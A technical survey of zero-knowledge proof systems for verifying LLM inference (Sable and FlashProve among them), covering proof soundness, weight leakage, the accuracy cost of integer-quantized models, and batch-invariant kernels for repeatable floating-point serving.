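A larger prime would avoid most of this work, but it would make the arithmetic slower. Numbers modulo Solberg's prime fit in 31 bits, so a GPU can multiply them quickly. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works modulo a 64-bit prime. Two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, used primes of more than 250 bits, large enough that no intermediate value in a transformer wraps around.

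### Opening a commitment by spot checks

The sumchecks leave the verifier with claims about committed values, such as the 12 and the 17 above. Sable, Solberg's system, checks these claims with a Reed–Solomon code, which stores data with enough redundancy that nobody can change a little of it unnoticed. To store the weights 3 and 5, for example, the prover treats them as the line 3 + 5x and writes down its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 13, 18 and 23. Any other pair of weights gives a different line, which matches at most one of these four values. Sable encodes columns of up to 2^23 values in the same way, writing down twice as many values as each column contains.

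The prover then hashes all the written values into a tree and bases the commitment on the hashes near the top. To prove that a claimed number is correct, the prover repeatedly folds the long list to half its length, using fresh random numbers, until the list is very short. The verifier checks the folding at 153 random places in the list.

A false claim can pass one of these spot checks with a probability of about 0.72, and all 153 with a probability of about 2^−73. The prover also has to solve a hash puzzle that takes about 2^30 attempts before it learns which places the verifier will check. Counting that work, Solberg puts the chance that cheating succeeds at about 2^−103 per attempt.

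### Earlier systems

zkLLM (2024) already combined sumcheck with lookups. According to Solberg, its largest test was a proof for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2,048 tokens, which took 803 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, wanted to catch providers that quietly deploy a smaller model to save money. Their system proved GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on a CPU.

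Both systems approximate the non-linear functions but do not specify the exact integer arithmetic that a provider has to run. A provider could use them to prove that some approximation of its model gives a certain answer, but they would not give it a complete function to run on its servers, so the fidelity gap remains. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which builds proofs from reusable operators, still lists a possible loss of numerical precision among the main difficulties of the field.

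DeepProve covers every generated token of a reply. Gailly and colleagues proved GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and Gemma 3, a newer model family from Google, at about 86, without a significant loss in accuracy. A verifier needs 1 to 3.7 seconds to check a proof. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

The start-up Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company's technical post gives early results on a single H100 and lists two limitations that the company calls temporary: a window of 16,000 tokens and integer quantization of the matrix products. The window is about the same size as Sable's, and Solberg accepts integer quantization on purpose.

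### FlashProve and Sable

Both systems from November 2026 are open source and prove an integer function on a single GPU. They differ in the kind of model, the length of text and what a proof covers.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters |
| GPU | One H100, 80 GB | One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
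| Proving time | About 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens; 106 to 477 MiB across three models |
| Time to check on one CPU core | 21 s | 19 s for 4,096 tokens; up to 56 s |
| Proving time relative to inference | About 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Tokens checked per proof | One by default | The whole reply |
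| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve starts from a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that a third party released. Like Qwen3-30B-A3B, Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning each token uses only a few of the many small networks in a layer. The prover does the arithmetic only for the networks in use, so its work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters that a token needs rather than on all 400 billion. It reads the weights from the computer's main memory during the proof. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, puts the requirement at about 290 GB of main memory, in addition to the one GPU.

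FlashProve is faster when it proves many requests together. Proving a single request of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute, or 17 tokens per second. In batches of 24, FlashProve reaches 111 tokens per second because the requests share the work of reading the weights. Batches of 64 are only slightly faster, at 123 tokens per second, and don't run reliably on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

Sable also gains from batches, though its batches are smaller. Proving four texts of 4,096 tokens together takes 253 seconds, compared with 370 seconds separately. A single text of 16,384 tokens has the same total but takes 398 seconds, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. Each text in these tests was a random prompt followed by only 16 generated tokens, but the split between prompt and output matters little because proving time depends mainly on total length.

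The table's two ratios of proving time to inference time have different baselines. Solberg's factor of 41 to 50 for Sable is relative to an engine that serves the integer function. Sable takes about 90 times as long as SGLang, a widely used serving program, running the same model in FP8. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, another common serving program, also in FP8. The two systems therefore have about the same overhead relative to the way providers serve models today.

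FlashProve is much faster than Sable for a mixture of experts. Solberg also proved Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. Those proofs took 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter and token as FlashProve's, partly because the work Sable does for attention and the commitment doesn't shrink when a token uses fewer parameters. On the dense Qwen2.5-32B, Sable takes about as long as FlashProve, at 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token compared with FlashProve's 0.56. zkLLM took about 30 picoseconds, though on a slower GPU.

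An audit is affordable at these prices. If each of the 10,000 exchanges in the earlier example ran to 4,096 tokens, Sable would need about 257 GPU-hours to prove them all, which would cost about $640 at the rental price of $2.50 per hour that Solberg assumes. The auditor would have to download about 1.4 terabytes of proofs and could check them in a little over two days on one CPU core. But the provider of a large public service would need many times its present number of GPUs to prove every reply.

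### What a valid proof covers

FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token the model reads. By default, as Solberg points out, each proof checks only one token, the greedy token that follows the text in the window. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 tokens in 223 seconds. To cover a 200-token reply this way, a provider would have to make 200 proofs, which would take about half an hour on one GPU and fill nearly four gigabytes.

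FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but it uses a looser standard than the greedy choice. Where more than one token meets that standard, the provider can choose between them, and an audit for dangerous behaviour may depend on that choice, such as whether a reply begins with "Sure" or "Sorry". FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling. It accepts replies that the provider has cut short, so a provider being audited could stop a harmful answer after its harmless opening paragraph and still have a valid proof.

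A Sable proof covers every generated token and the stopping rule, which ends a reply at its first end-of-reply token or at its maximum length, whichever comes first. At a temperature above zero, the proof also covers the random draws, using the seed that depends on the client's nonce. This check adds almost nothing to the proving time. For the audit of 10,000 prompts, Sable therefore proves the replies that the auditor needs to score, while FlashProve by default proves how each reply begins or how one particular text continues.

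With either system, the auditor needs to know which function the proof is about. Solberg's verifier gets the commitment to the weights and the hash that fixes the tables and other constants from a public registry, which lists both when the model is released. If the verifier took them from the server, a provider could choose tables that made its model look better. For an open model, anyone can recompute both values, though rounding may occasionally cause differences.

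A Sable proof also does not show how close the integer function is to the original model. Solberg treats that as a separate question that the provider has to answer with measurements. FlashProve has the same limit. Its greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text from WikiText-2 and 9.4% on another.

### How far to trust the proof systems

These protocols are complicated enough that a design error is a real possibility, as the gaps in Solberg's early bounds showed. Anthropic's team proved that FlashProve's protocol is sound, accepts honest proofs and reveals nothing about the weights. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers the protocol but not the programs that implement it, which are written in C++ and CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPUs. The team tested those programs in the ordinary way.

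If the prover's code miscalculates, the verifier should reject the proof, so the provider loses time but nobody is deceived. An error in the verifier could let a false proof through. In a system that hides the weights, an error in the prover can also do lasting damage by leaking them.

Solberg's soundness argument is on paper, and Solberg names a machine-checked proof as future work. Most of the argument applies published theorems directly. The exception is the spot checks, which cover columns of different lengths together and fold the list twice between commitments. Solberg knows of no published theorem for exactly this combination, so the argument combines results for simpler cases. The margin is wide, since the bound for this part is about 2^−164, against 2^−103 for the whole system.

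Both systems rely on hash functions instead of the pairing-based cryptography that zkLLM uses. A large quantum computer could break pairing-based cryptography, but Anthropic expects FlashProve to remain secure against one.

### What repeated proofs reveal

Each of Sable's proofs reveals some of the weights. In the small example above, the weights 3 and 5 became the four values 8, 13, 18 and 23. Anyone who sees two of the four can work out the line, and therefore both weights. In the same way, a column of 2^23 weights can be worked out from any 2^23 of its 2^24 stored values.

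Each proof opens 153 random groups of four values in every column, out of about 4.2 million groups. After T proofs, someone who has collected all of them holds, on average, a share of

1 − e^(−153T/2^22)

of the stored values. The share reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, and from then on ordinary linear algebra recovers every weight in the model. A single GPU that proves one text of 4,096 tokens after another would get there in about 20 days. The audit of 10,000 prompts, with one proof per prompt, would reveal about 31% of the stored values, and a second audit of the same size would bring the share to 52%.

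None of this matters for an open model, whose weights are public, and Solberg offers Sable only for such models. The proofs also reveal some of the model's intermediate values for the text it processed. If a provider put several clients' requests into one proof, each client would receive information about the others' prompts. A batch should therefore contain only one client's requests, or go to an auditor who is allowed to see all of them.

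FlashProve hides the weights, but doing so limits each commitment to 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24. The limit probably exists because schemes of this kind usually mix random values in with the weights before committing, and every opening uses some of them up. One H100 running continuously would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a thousand of them would take less than two days.

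Making a new commitment takes about 39 minutes, which is a small burden for a provider. But the new commitment is a different public value even if the weights are the same, and the audit's findings apply to the old one. The auditor could carry the findings over only if the provider showed that both commitments contain the same weights.

Solberg plans to hide the weights by having the provider send the client a second proof, which shows that Sable's verifier accepts the first. This outer proof would be short and zero-knowledge, and it would replace the large proof the client receives now. Much of the verifier's work is hashing, about 4.2 million hash steps for a text of 4,096 tokens. Solberg has built the hashing component, which would add about 6% to the proving time. The zero-knowledge layers don't exist yet.

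A model with closed weights would need one more check. Sable's bounds assume that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. If a provider committed to much larger weights, the sums could wrap around the prime and the proof would no longer guarantee anything. When the weights are open, an auditor can check that they are in range and recompute the commitment. An auditor who can't see the weights has reason to distrust the provider's commitment, so the provider would have to prove that all 33 billion weights are in range. It would have to do this only once per model, with fewer lookups than Sable already makes for a single text of 4,096 tokens, but Solberg hasn't built this part either.

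## What users lose when the integer model is served

When a provider serves Solberg's integer function, users receive exactly what the proof covers, which closes the fidelity gap. However, this model differs from the one its developer trained. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicts ordinary text noticeably worse than the original and does slightly worse on exams. It is about as fast as a conventional 8-bit version for a single user, but slower on a busy server.

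### Accuracy on text and exams

Solberg compared the integer version with the BF16 original and two conventional 8-bit versions. One uses FP8 for weights and activations. The other uses 8-bit integers (INT8) for both, with SmoothQuant to handle outliers. All four predicted the next token at about 297,000 positions in WikiText-2.

The usual measure of such predictions is perplexity. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

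exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

The integer model has a perplexity of 5.580, which is 8.3% higher than the BF16 model's 5.151. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5. The geometric mean probability of the right token falls from 19.4% with the BF16 model to 17.9% with the integer model.

The table below also gives agreement rates with BF16 and scores on two exams. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and a model's answer is the letter it scores highest. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems that the model works out in writing, and only the final number is graded.

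| Model | Version | Perplexity vs BF16 | Agreement rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | INT8 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Integer model | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | INT8 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
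| | Integer model | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | INT8 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | Integer model | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model misses about 200 more MMLU questions than BF16, which misses about 2,360. It also solves about eight fewer GSM8K problems, but that difference may well be due to chance. The GSM8K losses on the Qwen3 models are harder to attribute to chance. On Qwen3-32B, BF16 solved 54 problems that the integer model missed, and the integer model solved 31 that BF16 missed. A difference that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the counts were 50 and 32, a difference that would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

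Perplexity predicts these exam losses poorly. Of the three integer models, Qwen3-30B-A3B has the smallest rise in perplexity but the largest drop on MMLU. Solberg attributes the larger drop mainly to the model's narrower margins on exam questions, which let errors of about the same size change more answers.

Perplexity also doesn't measure closeness to the original. The INT8 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B has a slightly lower perplexity than BF16, but their greedy tokens differ at 4.5% of positions. The agreement rate measures closeness more directly, but it doesn't show whether a difference matters. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from BF16 at 13.7% of positions, but its greedy token matches the actual next token almost as often (60.4% of positions, compared with 62.0% for BF16). So at most of the positions where they differ, either both are wrong or the tokens only the integer model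 gets right offset those only BF16 gets right.

FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick agrees with its original more often, differing at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. The rate depends heavily on the model, so this doesn't prove that FlashProve's number format is better. With nearly the same format, Sable's three models differ from their originals at 11.3% to 17.6% of positions. FlashProve's developers ran no exams, so their results don't show what users lose because of these differences.

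### A change of answer style

Qwen3-32B lost most of its GSM8K points through an unexpected change in how it began its answers. The model can answer a problem directly or think aloud first, with an opening such as "Okay, let's see...". The BF16 version began 92 of its 1,319 answers (7%) by thinking aloud, while the integer version began 527 (40%) that way.

Both versions are less accurate when they think aloud. The integer model got 89.2% of its think-aloud answers right, compared with 94.2% of its direct answers. If it had kept BF16's mix of styles and its own accuracy in each, it would have scored about 93.9%, the same as BF16. But thinking aloud may not cause the errors, since the model could be switching to it on harder problems. The INT8 version also switched often, in 324 answers, and still scored slightly above BF16.

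A user would notice this change more than the lost 1.7 points. Thinking aloud makes answers longer, and Solberg had to raise the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens because many answers were cut off before the final number. The test prompts contained worked examples and none of the formatting a chat service normally adds, so the rate of switching could be quite different in a real product. Qwen3-30B-A3B never switched style under the same prompts.

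The main lesson for an audit is that test results for the original model don't carry over to the integer version. If a developer measured how often the BF16 model gives harmful replies and then served the integer model, similar exam scores wouldn't show that this rate had stayed the same. Qwen3-32B's exam scores were also similar, even though a third of its answers changed style. The developer has to repeat its safety tests on the integer model, and can then prove those results.

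### Which roundings cause the loss

To locate the loss, Solberg made one step of the function more precise at a time, left the rest unchanged, and measured the perplexity again. The gap between two versions is the difference between the logarithms of their perplexities, which is about 0.080 for Qwen2.5-32B and its integer version.

Widening the queries and keys in attention from 8 to 12 bits cut the gap by 37%, to 0.050, and raised the agreement rate from 86.3% to 88.6%. No other change helped much. Computing the softmax in floating point made no real difference, although a careless integer softmax can go badly wrong. Giving the SiLU function four more bits had no effect, and a 16-bit result from the up projection, one of the three feed-forward matrices, removed 3% of the gap. Making all four changes together was no better than widening the queries and keys alone. Solberg also calibrated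 the model on Wikipedia text instead of technical text, with no real effect.

Queries and keys probably matter so much because their errors pass through an exponential. If rounding raises an attention score by 0.3, it multiplies the token's weight before normalization by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Computing the softmax more precisely can't correct this error.

These experiments leave about 63% of the gap unexplained on Qwen2.5-32B. The likely causes are the 8-bit values in attention and the 8-bit rows that enter each matrix product. On Qwen3-32B, Solberg also tested the rows and found that the input of the down projection, the last matrix of the feed-forward network, mattered most. Leaving this row unrounded removed 57% of the gap, and giving it 9 bits instead of 8 removed 46%. Widening the queries and keys removed only 21%.

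Outliers are likely in the down projection's input, a row of 25,600 entries, because each entry is the product of two numbers that can both be large. Solberg's conversion uses a rotation to spread outliers, but it acts on the residual stream and does not reach this row. The row also shares a single scale, which must be a power of two. If the largest entry is slightly too big for one scale, the whole row must use the next, which is twice as large and leaves nearly half of the 8-bit range unused. A ninth bit can make up for the lost precision.

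For Qwen3-30B-A3B, wider queries and keys removed 145% of the gap, so the perplexity fell below BF16's. Making every tested step more precise at once removed only 45%. The effects aren't additive, perhaps because some errors offset others. The gap was only 2% on the 24 stretches of text in the test, so the experiment provides little evidence about the smaller effects.

### The price of more precision

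The simplest improvement was Solberg's better division of precision between queries and keys, which changes only the calibration. It reduced the excess perplexity of Qwen3-32B from 8.6% to 6.6% and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 4.1% to 1.9%. Their MMLU scores rose by 2.6 and 3.0 points, more than the MMLU loss that remains. Solberg didn't apply this change to Qwen2.5-32B.

The existing proof could also accommodate a ninth bit for the down projection's input. The sum of the 25,600 products of an input row and a column of weights would be at most about 829 million, still far enough below the prime. Solberg tried the ninth bit on an earlier calibration of Qwen3-32B. Perplexity and MMLU improved, but the GSM8K score fell. Because answers were limited to 256 tokens, a change in their style could have caused the fall. The released function therefore still uses 8 bits.

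Twelve-bit queries and keys would take longer to prove because attention scores could reach about a billion, far beyond the 8.4 million entries of the exponential table. The function would have to round each score before looking it up, and the prover would have to prove each rounding. Solberg estimates that this would add 30% to the proving time of Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. These estimates are rough because they come from a model of proving time that put Sable's totals well below the measured ones.

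The wider numbers would also affect serving, because scores of up to a billion exceed the range in which Solberg's engine can compute attention exactly. The wider numbers would reduce the excess perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B from 8.3% to 5.1%, but that is still well above the excess for FP8 or INT8.

### Waiting for the reply

A server answers a request in two stages. During prefill it reads the whole prompt while the user waits for the first token. During decoding it produces the reply one token at a time. Solberg timed both stages on one GPU, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512. The FP8 and BF16 versions ran in SGLang, and the integer model ran in an engine written for it. The times for complete replies below are calculated from the other figures.

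| | Integer model | FP8 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request: prefill | 1.24 s | 0.46 s | 0.72 s |
| One request: tokens per second | 27.5 | 25.3 | 21.0 |
| One request: complete reply | 20 s | 21 s | 25 s |
| 32 requests: prefill | 38.8 s | 14.6 s | 23.2 s |
| 32 requests: tokens per second, all together | 428.5 | 542.0 | 269.7 |
| 32 requests: all replies complete | 77 s | 45 s | 84 s |

When serving a single request, the GPU spends most of its decoding time reading weights from memory. The integer model's weights take 8 bits each, the same as FP8 and half as many as BF16, so it decodes at about the same speed as FP8. Compared with FP8, a lone user waits 0.8 seconds longer for the first token but gets the end of the reply slightly sooner.

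With 32 requests, the GPU reads each weight once for all of them, so arithmetic takes more of the time. The integer model then decodes at 79% of the FP8 rate, and its prefill takes 2.7 times as long. For this mix of long prompts and fairly short replies, a provider would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs as with FP8 to serve the same traffic. The integer model still finishes before BF16, but this overstates its advantage because the BF16 weights left too little memory for 32 conversations, and SGLang could run only about 19 at a time.

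Solberg describes these delays as ones any exact scheme would have, but the software causes part of them. The engine prefills only two prompts at a time, while SGLang groups more of them and runs highly tuned code. The engine also computes its 8-bit matrix products with a routine designed for an older generation of GPUs. A large provider's engineers could presumably speed up both. The exact attention and the many small rounding steps would be harder to speed up, because they are part of the function's definition.

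The software is furthest behind on mixtures of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, so it should be much faster. In Solberg's engine it decodes a single request at 5.0 tokens per second, compared with 26.6 for Qwen3-32B, because the engine's routine for the experts, taken from the prover, is inefficient for one token at a time. With 32 requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B reaches 131 tokens per second and Qwen3-32B reaches 412. A provider would have to fix this before offering the integer version of a mixture of experts as a product.

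Proving is far slower than any of this, but it happens after the reply and doesn't have to delay it. Song's system for floating-point models also runs it in the background. Users have to wait only if they need the proof before acting on the answer. With FlashProve, making and checking a single proof takes well over a minute. An auditor collecting proofs for a report can wait that long, but someone mid-conversation probably can't. The paper *Maverick* (2026) proposes a faster method in which the client checks the server's matrix products itself.

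### How much of the loss is inherent

Integer arithmetic itself reduces accuracy very little, as Karim's test with 19-bit weights showed. The loss comes from the narrow formats that make proofs and serving fast, and it depends on how well a designer uses the available bits.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, simulated number formats suitable for proofs on nine language models. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times that of BF16. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it rose to more than ten times the BF16 level for most models. Most needed 12- or 14-bit activations to come close to the original.

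Solberg's function also rounds the activations that enter its matrix products to 8 bits, yet its perplexity rises by only 2 to 8%, probably because of how it chooses scales. Yoon and colleagues fixed one scale for each table of activations in advance, using sample text, because choosing scales while the model runs can make proofs require much more computation. A single outlier in the sample then makes the scale too coarse for every other value. Solberg spreads outliers with a rotation and picks a new exponent for every row, which the prover can justify with a few extra lookups per row.

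In another example, Yoon and colleagues replaced the inverse square root in the normalization step with a table of 65,536 evenly spaced entries. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so the entries were almost exactly 1 apart and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. The model's perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. With a table of 16.8 million entries, perplexity was within 0.2% of the version with exact functions, both in this model and in three others. But enlarging two other tables in GPT-2 to that size made the proof take 2.6 times as long.

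Solberg's function avoids the problem with a table of only 49,152 entries. It rescales each input before the lookup, so small inputs get the same relative precision as large ones. Without rescaling, avoiding the problem would take a table hundreds of times larger.

Extra bits can also add little proving time, as long as the numbers stay smaller than the prime. Yoon and colleagues found that the proving time for GPT-2 hardly changed between 8 and 16 bits. With a 31-bit prime like Sable's, however, products and sums of wide numbers soon become too large, and the prover has to split each value into several parts. FlashProve's 64-bit prime allows larger values.

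### The formats that models ship in

BF16 is a strict baseline, because many users are already served less precise models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists FP8 versions of recent open models from Alibaba (Qwen3.6), the Chinese company MiniMax (M2) and Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Super). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from another Chinese developer, mixes FP8 with FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and averages less than five bits per parameter. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 7.6% higher perplexity than the FP8 version, and scores 1.2 points lower on MMLU and 0.4 points lower on GSM8K.

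A model that ships in eight or four bits still loses precision when converted to Solberg's format. FP8 keeps fewer significant digits than an 8-bit integer, but each number has its own exponent, so one outlier doesn't force small values to round to zero. In the common variant of FP8, the largest value is 448 and the smallest positive one is 1/512. Writing all of its values exactly as integers with one shared scale would take 18 bits plus a sign bit, so converting them to 8-bit integers rounds them a second time.

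FP4 values fit because they run from 0 to 6, and doubling them gives integers no larger than 12. But such formats usually give each block of 16 or 32 weights its own scale, so the scale changes in the middle of a sum, which Solberg's function doesn't allow. A proof system for these models would need to either prove a separate shift for every block or convert the weights again.

### Training for the integer format

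All the losses above come from converting a finished model. A developer could instead train the model to tolerate rounding, a method called quantization-aware training. At every training step, the computer rounds weights and activations as the final integer model would, but applies its corrections to a more precise copy of the weights. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Developers usually treat the slope as 1 instead. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work after rounding.

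Jacob's team at Google trained its image models for phones this way, and Waiwitlikhit's team went further and trained in fixed-point numbers from the start. Both teams used models much smaller than a modern chatbot, and their results don't show how much of an 8% rise in perplexity such training would remove.

Solberg converted finished language models without further training, as did Yoon and colleagues, and FlashProve starts from someone else's 4-bit release. Their figures therefore show what a provider loses if it only converts the model. Solberg's function would be a well-defined target for training, since every rounding rule is public and the exponents that cause problems are known. Training would probably help most with the queries, the keys and the down projection's input, where it could reduce extreme values without adding bits to the proof.

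Only some providers are equipped to do this. The developer of a model has the training data, the computers and the tests to check the result. A company that only hosts an open model may have none of these and would have to fine-tune on other data, which can change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to rounding.

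## Making floating-point inference repeatable

In BF16, 256 + 1 + 1 can come to 256 or 258, depending on the order of addition. Solberg's integer function avoids this problem, but a provider that keeps its floating-point model can end up computing a slightly different function from one request to the next. An auditor can't say exactly what the server computes until the provider fixes the order of every sum.

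Real errors are smaller than in this example, because GPUs usually add in a 32-bit format and round only the total to BF16. But a large model computes millions of sums for every token, and some totals lie so close to a rounding boundary that adding the same numbers in a different order changes the BF16 result.

### What changes the order

A language model server that processed exactly the same requests in the same groups would return the same replies. Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation for varying replies, that a GPU adds its threads' results in the unpredictable order they finish, does not apply to language models. Some GPU programs do add results this way, but running a language model normally involves none of them. Multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

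In practice, the way a GPU groups the additions in a sum can change with how busy the server is, because the server combines waiting requests into batches whose size depends on load. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in a test with huge terms that mostly cancel. The GPU had divided the row's sums differently because it had more rows to work on. The values in the other rows did not affect the result.

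Some of these differences arise inside kernels, the GPU programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix product. Others arise because the serving program chooses a kernel and its settings for each batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) traced several of these choices in vLLM and SGLang in *Detent*. The batch can determine how many pieces attention cuts a long text into, and how several GPUs combine their partial results. A server also groups the attention keys differently when it reads 100 tokens as a prompt and then generates 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. *Vosti* (2026) concludes that determinism must hold across the whole system, because a perfect kernel can't compensate for a scheduler or cache that gives it different input.

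Software can control the order in which it calls a GPU's tensor cores, but the chip fixes the order and precision of the additions inside them. Nvidia's GPUs do most matrix products on these units, which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Nvidia only partly documents their arithmetic, so Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked it out in *Hawkeye* by feeding in very large and very small numbers and checking which ones survived in the result. For each sum of 16 products, an Ampere chip such as the A100 adds the first eight to the running total, cuts off the surplus digits, and then adds the other eight. A Hopper chip such as the H100 adds all 16 together and keeps one more binary digit.

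### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A change in the last digit can swap the greedy token with the runner-up only where their scores are nearly equal. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always took the greedy token. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

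In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 350 requests from a chat dataset, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two replies to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most replies differed again almost immediately.

In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also change which small networks, called experts, a layer uses for a token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses the eight experts with the highest scores, so if the eighth and ninth scores are nearly tied, a tiny error can replace the eighth expert with the ninth. The layer then applies different weights to the token, and the resulting change can be far larger than the error that caused it.

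Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K problems through SGLang at three levels of load, using greedy decoding each time. Load alone changed the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 484 from Llama-3.1-70B, which has no experts. The experts may explain part of this difference, but the models also differ in size and training. The final answer changed on 33 problems for Qwen and 16 for Llama. Qwen's overall accuracy barely moved, staying between 93.7% and 94.0%. A count of rare events, such as three harmful replies in 10,000, would be more sensitive to these changes.

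### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each row in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalization, matrix products and attention, the three operations in a transformer that involve long sums. Functions that act on one number at a time, such as SiLU, normally need no change.

Normalization sums the squares of a row's entries. When there are many rows, each GPU core sums whole rows by itself. When there are only a few, most cores would be idle, so an ordinary kernel splits each row among several cores and then adds the partial sums, which changes the order of addition. The simplest batch-invariant kernel never splits rows and leaves the extra cores idle. The slowdown is tolerable because small batches finish quickly anyway.

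To compute a matrix product, a kernel divides the output into tiles of, say, 128 by 128 entries, and one core computes each tile's sums from start to finish. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 such tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so ordinary kernels split each sum across several cores. For small batches they may also use a different tensor-core instruction, which can add the terms in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch.

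Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger gap when they tested the same kernels on a matrix product from Llama-3.1-8B, where the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS at 527. They attribute the gap partly to features of newer GPUs that the kernel doesn't use, so better engineering could recover some of the lost speed.

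Attention is the hardest of the three because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, whose keys and values the server keeps in a cache. Suppose the cache holds 80 tokens, 48 new ones arrive, and the kernel works in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks, so the kernel groups the sums differently. The fix is to write the new keys and values into the cache first, then process all 128 tokens as one sequence.

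During decoding, each request has only one new token, so the kernel has to divide the earlier tokens among several cores to keep the GPU busy. An ordinary kernel uses as many equal pieces as this requires, so 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250, or two of 500 on a busier server. Always using four pieces wouldn't help, because the boundaries would still depend on how much of the text the server handles in one step. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens form three full pieces and one of 232, and the boundaries stay at 256, 512 and 768 however long the text becomes.

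With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both serving programs now have a deterministic mode that follows this approach. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still labels its mode as beta. The mode supports GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and its developers have checked it on dozens of models, including Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1. When several GPUs share a model, the mode adds their partial results in a fixed order.

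These modes are slow on a busy server. Xin and colleagues tested them with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s. Depending on the workload, SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The most extreme figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. A single deterministic request can also slow down the others. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply.

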